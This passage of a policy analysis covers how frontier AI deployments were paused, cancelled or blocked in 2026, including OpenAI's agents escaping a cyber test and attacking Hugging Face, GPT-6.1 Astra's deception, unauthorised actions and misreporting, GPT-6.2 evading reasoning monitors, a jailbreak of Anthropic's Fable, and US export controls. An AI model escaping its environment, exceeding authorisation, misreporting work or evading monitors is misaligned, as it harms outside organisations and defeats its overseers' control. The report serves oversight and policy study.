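OpenAI also stopped some of its internal work twice. In July, its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, and held back larger training runs for future versions until it had set stricter security requirements. The large run it had paused restarted on 28 August. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

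The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a supposedly offline training run reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which does not fit an 11-day pause.)

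OpenAI used the time to have AI agents attack its own research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that gave models limited internet access. OpenAI has since trained its frontier models with no internet access. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several more vulnerabilities.

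These pauses covered internal use, which most limits on release do not restrict. But OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. A rival that had promised to wait as long as OpenAI did would have needed a faster way to learn of the restart.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it would not, because the model had done worse than its predecessor in internal safety tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive, went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users about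 its work.

In this case OpenAI withheld the whole model from every customer. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* says OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The cancelled release had been planned for October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra.

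It is hard to tell whether the delay fixed the problem. According to the system card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by Zvi, the new model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It may still be much better behaved than GPT-6.1 was. But OpenAI set the standard and judged both models against it, so outsiders can't easily check that it was as strict in November as in September.

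### Why the limits held without a law

By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which made the danger hard to dismiss. Another harmful release would have exposed the company to lawsuits and political attack when it was already under scrutiny. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents. No law required OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company faced a near-term threat of legal restrictions.

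The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra also made it a worse product. Companies buy such a model to do long tasks with little supervision, and they can't rely on one that misreports its work or uses tools without permission. But OpenAI also wanted the model to persist with difficult tasks, and a persistent model can exceed its authorisation. Even so, a cautious product manager might have cancelled the release for commercial reasons alone.

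Developers can still sell the restricted hacking functions to selected users, which reduces the revenue they lose by restricting them. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, a partner that makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 discovered vulnerabilities at roughly twice the rate of its predecessor. Anthropic charges the same price per token for Mythos 5.2, which it sells to vetted partners, as for Fable 5.2, which it sells to the public.

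OpenAI also had other models to sell after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It kept GPT-6 Astra on the market and sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a lighter model that it says comes close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost. The list prices match that ratio. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives prices per million input and output tokens of $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6 Astra must have cost $10 and $50.

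If Sol was that close, OpenAI gave up only a few weeks of the extra money customers would have paid for the hardest tasks. But the performance claim comes from OpenAI, and a small gap on an easy test can hide a larger one on difficult work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports similar figures for the next generation, with GPT-6.2 Sol scoring within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding test, again at about a fifth of the cost.

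The restraint still had drawbacks. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference, the same day Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5. Infobae reports that OpenAI's stricter limits on cyber help also made the GPT-6.2 models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for legitimate security work. But no developer gave up its place at the frontier in any of these cases.

### How followers wear a restriction down

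A restriction keeps a capability from attackers only until someone else offers the same capability unrestricted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model similar in ability to Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the range is January to April 2027. Once such an open-weight model is released, attackers could remove its safeguards by training it further.

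These dates are rough. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a certain score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch uses a general index that combines many benchmarks, so its average may hide a longer lag in hacking. Models tuned to well-known tests will also look closer to the frontier than they are. The institute's estimate is more relevant here because it concerns cyber tasks, but a model can solve set exercises and still fail against a network whose defenders respond. The estimate also dates from July, too early to include GPT-6 Astra. A lag measured from public release also leaves out the time when only the developer had the model.

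Developers that are behind can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have strengthened their protections against it. Capabilities also spread between a single company's models. In an OpenAI test on recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6 Astra ran its own code in 31.5% of attempts. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheap everyday model that OpenAI released eleven weeks later, did so in 50.5%. OpenAI rated Sol as Critical too and sold it with tighter default limits on cyber help.

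As followers catch up, the argument that releasing a model would add little risk gets stronger, while the developer that holds back keeps losing sales. A rival with closed models could create the same pressure sooner. If OpenAI had sold Astra's hacking functions to everyone in September, Anthropic would have had much less reason to keep vetting customers for Mythos. The two companies restricted the same kind of capability at the same time, but neither was bound to continue if the other stopped.

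A temporary restriction can still do lasting good if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Grinstead said that each round of work with Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" in Firefox. Attackers cannot exploit flaws that Mozilla fixes before an open-weight model arrives. But each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed, and many other organisations fix their software more slowly, so four months of early access probably protects a well-staffed browser team much better than a hospital.

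### How much the restraint proves

One reading of these cases is that voluntary restraint works when the danger is visible. Two fierce competitors held back valuable products within months of each other and acted faster than a legislature could have. OpenAI did so while seeking investment. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over faults that only its own staff had seen, which suggests that incidents with earlier models can make a developer more careful with the next one.

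A decision that the developer can reverse alone is arguably not a binding limit. OpenAI resumed training when it judged its own safeguards adequate, and it decided for itself that GPT-6.2 was fit to release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the new Astra appeared days before Anthropic's stock market debut. That timing doesn't show that competition lowered OpenAI's standard for release, but if it did, no outsider had the power to make OpenAI wait.

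The first reading explains why the developers acted in 2026, and the second is the better guide to whether they would do so again if they had more to lose. In each case the danger was new, the delay was short or covered only some functions, and the developer had a similar product to sell. Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions in 2026 do not show what a developer would do in a harder case, where it has fallen behind, has one new model that could restore its position, and finds an ambiguous warning in its own tests.

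## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline

OpenAI and Anthropic could reverse most of those decisions at will, but in June 2026 the US government stopped a deployment that the developer wanted to continue. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off both models for every customer within hours. The department lifted the order 18 days later. It had issued the order under export control law, which governs what US companies may send abroad. It is still unclear whether that law covers the use of an AI model over the internet.

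### From launch to lifting

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June. The public got Fable, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of partners got Mythos, which had fewer. The later 5.2 versions were split the same way. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

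Researchers at Amazon then reported a way past Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had commercial reasons not to raise a false alarm. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An unnamed official told Axios much the same (Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*).

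Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request. Anthropic says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm without details of the concern, and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a single narrow bypass. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

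Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter, held regular calls with the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions.

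On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable to users worldwide the next day.

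### How a letter about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

Commerce gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which the order used.

1. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, with no published draft and no public comment.
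2. The licence requirement covers exports in the ordinary sense, from the United States to another country. Lutnick applied it to every destination in the world.
3. It also covers "deemed exports." A company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has, in law, exported it to that person's home country.
4. A company that exports without the licence breaks the law. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties."

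BIS had often sent such letters before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes them as a fairly regular way to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often followed by public rules. Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Those letters covered named products and a few suspect customers, whereas the June letter made nearly everyone in the world subject to a licence requirement.

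Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this provision before. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows Commerce to send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

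The deemed-export rule explains why Americans lost access too. If the order had covered only exports across the border, Anthropic could have tried to block foreign locations and kept serving users in the US. But a Canadian engineer working in Chicago also counted as a foreign person, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, so there was no time to develop such a check. The only sure way to comply was to turn both models off for all customers.

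The order also made it unlawful for Anthropic's foreign staff, but not its American staff, to use either model. Rozenshtein points out that such a control can exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. It also bases internal access on nationality, although the risks of internal use depend much more on what a model is allowed to do.

### Whether remote use is an export

When a customer sends a prompt to Fable, the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and the customer receives only the answer. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might be controlling, each with a different legal case: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model.

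Export law fits a model's weights best, because the weights are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights would have applied only to foreign staff at Anthropic who handle them.

The models' outputs are a more inventive basis for the order. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might count as technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not identify any outputs or any controlled items they would help make.

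Access is the hardest to defend, and it is what the order restricted in practice. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks that authority now. That inference is reasonable but not proof, since legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

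*Harvard Law Review* expects Commerce to argue that access gives away some of the technology, because foreign laboratories can use it for distillation. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of extracting capabilities this way, so the argument has some force. The essay replies by analogy that the deemed-export rule expressly exempts the version of ordinary software that a computer runs, even though engineers can, with effort, recover the source code from it. Distillation also takes a very large number of queries, so the risk could justify a limit on bulk use, but hardly a ban on a foreign lawyer asking Fable to summarise a contract.

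Commerce might have used sanctions law, under which the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But that law forbids controls on "informational materials," which arguably include a model's answers. *Harvard Law Review* concludes that no single regime squarely supports the order.

Another difficulty is that Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but Lutnick used it to stop access by a wide range of users, including Norwegian hospitals and Canadian law firms. Four members of the US House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, also asked him on 18 June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before the department controls an emerging technology.

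### The government's answer

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. He said that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government had evaluated the risk itself, and that such evaluations are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

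Kessler's reported answers cover procedure and evidence. They do not explain why remote use counts as an export or settle the question about public notice.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case once the controls were gone, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court did not settle whether the order was lawful. Anthropic had complied within hours and negotiated. A developer with a new model to sell can't easily wait for a judgment, so even a legally doubtful order can bind it for as long as the government needs.

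### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic's main objection was that rival models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, reproduced those results. If so, attackers could use other models to get whatever the shutdown denied them. Anthropic also argued that perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible for any developer today, and that applying that standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

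Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The comparison is more credible because the cybersecurity specialists who signed the open letter supported the company, and because Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department has not published a contrary assessment.

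The government considered the weakness much more serious. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Fable 5 gave anyone with an account access to a newer model than the restricted Mythos Preview, and only the safeguards kept those users from the model's full abilities. The discovery of one bypass within days was some evidence that others existed.

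There is also a good general case for stopping a model before the facts are clear. Stopping it is worthwhile when the probability that a bypass is serious, multiplied by the daily harm a serious bypass would do, is greater than the daily harm of a shutdown. If a serious bypass would do fifty times as much harm each day as a shutdown, any chance above 2% is enough. A shutdown can also be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid.

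The same reasoning limits how long the stop should last. *H* should include only the harm that attackers could not do with another model, so it is close to zero for the reported bypass if Anthropic's comparison is correct. That leaves the fear of undiscovered bypasses, which applies to every model on the market. A pause of a few days for testing seems defensible given what officials may have believed on 12 June. Eighteen days are harder to justify unless the government has evidence it has not published, and Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", with no date for a review.

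### What Anthropic agreed to

Spencer Fane lists three commitments that Lutnick named in his letter of 30 June. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The precise terms are not public. Lutnick's explanation on X was that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

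Anthropic's account is more specific. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. It made four promises as well:

- For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, designated officials will get early access to the model and its safeguards and can test both before broad release.
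- Anthropic will notify the government quickly of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard.

None of these promises lets an official veto a release, but in the last paragraph of his letter Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Kessler told the committee that other companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the ..." if they ignore the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409. President Trump had signed that order ten days before the letter to Anthropic.

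### The order against the six tests

The order was better able to stop a deployment than any company policy. Anthropic thought the decision was wrong but obeyed the same evening. Such an order depends on the developer running the model on its own servers and being within reach of US law. The regulations exempt software already in wide circulation, so a similar order might have no legal force over published weights.

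The order came three days after release, although the government had tested Fable before launch and could have raised its objections then.

Someone other than the developer made the decision, but it is doubtful that he was impartial. Relations between Anthropic and the administration had broken down after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February and March the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind those actions "slim." Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon.

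Other evidence suggests that officials did want the model back. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped to see Fable in general release "as soon as possible," according to InfoQ (2026), and Lutnick lifted the controls in under three weeks. He later said that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). A developer learns little from that comment about how safe its next model has to be to avoid similar controls.

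The order's greatest weakness as a limit is that it had no published standard for what would trigger it. A company could not have tested its model against the standard beforehand, and no outsider can check afterwards whether Fable met it. Five members of the US Senate (2026) asked the administration in August how it would tell an isolated bypass from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler had said of public, industry-wide rules, "I think that's going to happen."

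Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could write such rules by identifying the technical features that worry it and publishing a control on every model that has them. Anthropic is meanwhile working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. A scale like this could become a checkable trigger for controls, although the companies writing it are among those it would restrain.

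The consequences of a breach are harder to judge. Kessler's written testimony for the July hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), lists recent settlements and penalties for export violations. The largest is $252 million, for Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. A fine of that size would have been less than 0.03% of Anthropic's latest valuation, which was above $900 billion according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). But a breach would almost certainly have been detected, because anyone could see whether Fable was still online. Anthropic had also just filed to sell shares to the public, so criminal charges would have been a far greater threat to it than a fine.

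The order covered one developer. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities, although OpenAI did restrict GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks later. Restricting one developer is the one-sided penalty of the two-developer game, and it also gives that developer's customers a reason to leave. The senators feared that those customers would go to China, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's shares roughly doubled after the order, though the rise may have had other causes. Export controls have long raised this concern. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict US rules on night vision equipment, satellites and encryption pushed buyers towards foreign alternatives.

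Anthropic had no easy way out of the order, because it could not rewrite it as it had rewritten its own policy. But the government could easily end the restriction with a letter from Lutnick, on terms he negotiated in private. He also had a competitive reason to do it soon. As Rozenshtein observes, a long ban on a leading American model could have shaken confidence in the whole US industry.

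## Voluntary federal review and the White House accord

Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, established the voluntary review that Kessler warned other companies not to ignore. The order invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release, and its text states that it creates no licensing requirement. Before the end of June, OpenAI was holding back a finished model at the government's request.

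### What the order sets up

The order's review concerns only one kind of danger, a model's ability to attack computer systems. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a process with three parts:

1. Officials measure a model's cyber capabilities on a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model."
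2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The text places the 30-day review before release to partners, though press accounts usually describe it as a review before public release. A developer that gives its partners the model a month before the public might therefore show it to officials two months before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, and a developer could offer less.

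The order has no provision for cases in which officials are concerned by what they find. A developer may release its model when the review period ends, even if it has not heard back from them.

The threshold is secret, so a developer can't test its own model against it. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, adds that the NSA director can designate a model whether or not its developer asks, and that officials share assessments only "as appropriate." She accepts that the test questions must stay secret, since developers who knew the questions would tune their models to them. But she argues the government could publish a common method and accredit outside assessors, while keeping only the details of threats classified.

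The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, but the order gave the decisive judgment to the NSA. Tillipman cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that, a week after the signing, officials told CAISI to stop publishing on its assessments while they implemented the order.

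### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with technology executives in the Oval Office, but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump disliked "certain aspects" of the order, and that David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly telephoned him. The window was 90 days in the draft, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware, and 30 days in the version he signed twelve days later.

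Tillipman writes that the loudest public objection to the draft was that it would slow American developers in the race with China. A narrower worry was that voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also attributes the draft's withdrawal to concerns about US competitiveness.

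Competition therefore cut the review from 90 days to 30 before anyone had used it. The objection had some merit. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, a 90-day review could take up three quarters of that lead and a 30-day review one quarter. But a review, like any limit that applies only to release, delays sales much more than research. The shorter review also gives officials enough time to run a benchmark, but probably not to study how people would misuse a model in practice.

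### GPT-5.6 waits for clearance

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but that day it gave only a limited preview to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's statement that the government had requested this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company was trying to reach general availability as fast as it could. *Axios* reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

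Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the preview. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, and the news site PYMNTS says the administration approved them. Officials would have had much more power if they could reject partners than if they were only told who the partners were.

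When the government asked OpenAI to wait, it had not finished writing its review framework, which wasn't due until 1 August. Outsiders had no standard for judging the clearance. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to *Politico* quoted by PYMNTS.

### Why a developer would comply

Self-interest partly explains the companies' support. Tillipman points out that they expected to help write the framework, and that joining a voluntary scheme is the best argument against a compulsory one. Altman said the order "gets the balance right," and Anthropic also welcomed it.

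An agency that buys AI can also make participation in the review a requirement for a contract, or give participating bidders a better score. Tillipman thinks the better score is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone has announced a mandate. A developer that never sells to the government may face the same terms through a cloud provider or contractor that builds on its model.

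Voluntary federal schemes have become requirements in this way before. FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, began as guidance on how agencies should authorise those services. It soon became a practical requirement for selling to them, and Congress later wrote it into law. Tillipman's argument about AI is still a forecast, and she cites no contract that already requires a developer to join the review. Her forecast also depends on how much a developer values federal business. A company that expects to earn far more from an early public launch could forgo federal contracts.

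Export controls are quicker and harder to ignore. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, treats the June order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later frontier model. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks after that order, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI's managers almost certainly knew what had happened to Anthropic, though the timing doesn't prove that they feared the same treatment.

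Developers also had an earlier example in the supply chain risk designation and the federal ban on Anthropic's products. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but by then, Tillipman writes, every other frontier developer had seen what could happen to a company that defied the government. A developer that refuses a request can't know whether officials will do nothing, withhold a contract or shut down its product. In the two-developer game, that uncertainty works like an expected penalty for refusing, even though no rule defines an offence.

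An essay in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose permits without a statute. That is probably true of formal permits, but a request is much harder to challenge, because the developer has agreed to it and there may be no government decision for a judge to review. Tillipman thinks contract disputes could cover the visible terms of a tender, but not necessarily the classified benchmark behind them.

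All this pressure depends on how exposed a developer is to the US government. A Chinese company that publishes its model's weights has no federal contracts to lose. Stratfor warns that limits on American releases could let Chinese rivals beat American companies at developing and selling models.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration calls the review voluntary, and the text of the order supports that description. The Center for American Progress calls the system de facto licensing because the administration now sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when a company may release its model. The think tank worries that a president could show favouritism by making one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the other, or by holding back one company's model while clearing that of a rival in which his family had invested.

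The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also objects to discretion without clear limits. The Brennan Center (2026), which studies law and democracy, suggested that the action against Fable might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

One of these critics, the Center for American Progress, accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

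The word "licensing" fits what happened with GPT-5.6, since OpenAI wanted to launch, waited, and launched when officials agreed. The evidence for later models is thinner. In September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process was "productive," according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI said its own work on safeguards had delayed Astra, and there is no public evidence that officials held the model up. The administration seems able to delay a launch when it chooses. That is less predictable than a licence that every developer must obtain, so a developer deciding whether to wait can't assume that its rivals will have to wait too.

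### The framework that officials finished in August

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration briefed companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, and that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. The Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* cited an *Axios* report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The two reports are compatible if the companies had seen the draft but not the final version.

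The benchmark is classified, and the official told *Axios* that the White House would not necessarily publish unclassified material either. Neither the government nor a developer has to disclose the result of a review, or even that one took place. A company outside the briefings would therefore struggle to decide whether to join, and a developer that had agreed to wait could not easily confirm that its rivals were also waiting.

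The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects the UK AI Security Institute, which tested both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### The accord of 29 September

After a summer in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page agreement at the White House. Some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and others the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the second name as the subtitle.

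The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign. Each signatory company promised four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from gaining unintended access to technical systems.
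- An internal team will check that these controls work and fix problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and ensure that the company deals with what they reveal.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as saying that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

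None of these terms forbids or delays a release. The accord has no capability threshold and no test that a model must pass, so it is not a deployment limit in itself, though one could be built partly on its terms. An auditor who found a serious fault would report it to the company's own board committee, which would decide what to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, at least until the signatories agree on standards.

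The accord sets no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding," and the law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), finds no formal enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and is investigating several leading AI companies, may be able to enforce it indirectly. A company that falsely told customers it had carried out the promised audits might face a deception claim. Such a claim would punish the false statement but would not stop the company from deploying the model.

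A new federal body may look for other ways to use existing law. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to Baker Botts, part of its task is to consider how liability laws could hold AI companies accountable. Its report is due within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That puts the deadline at about 1 February 2027.

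After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the signatories had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders should be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor had enough access to find problems.

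### How companies kept their 2023 promises

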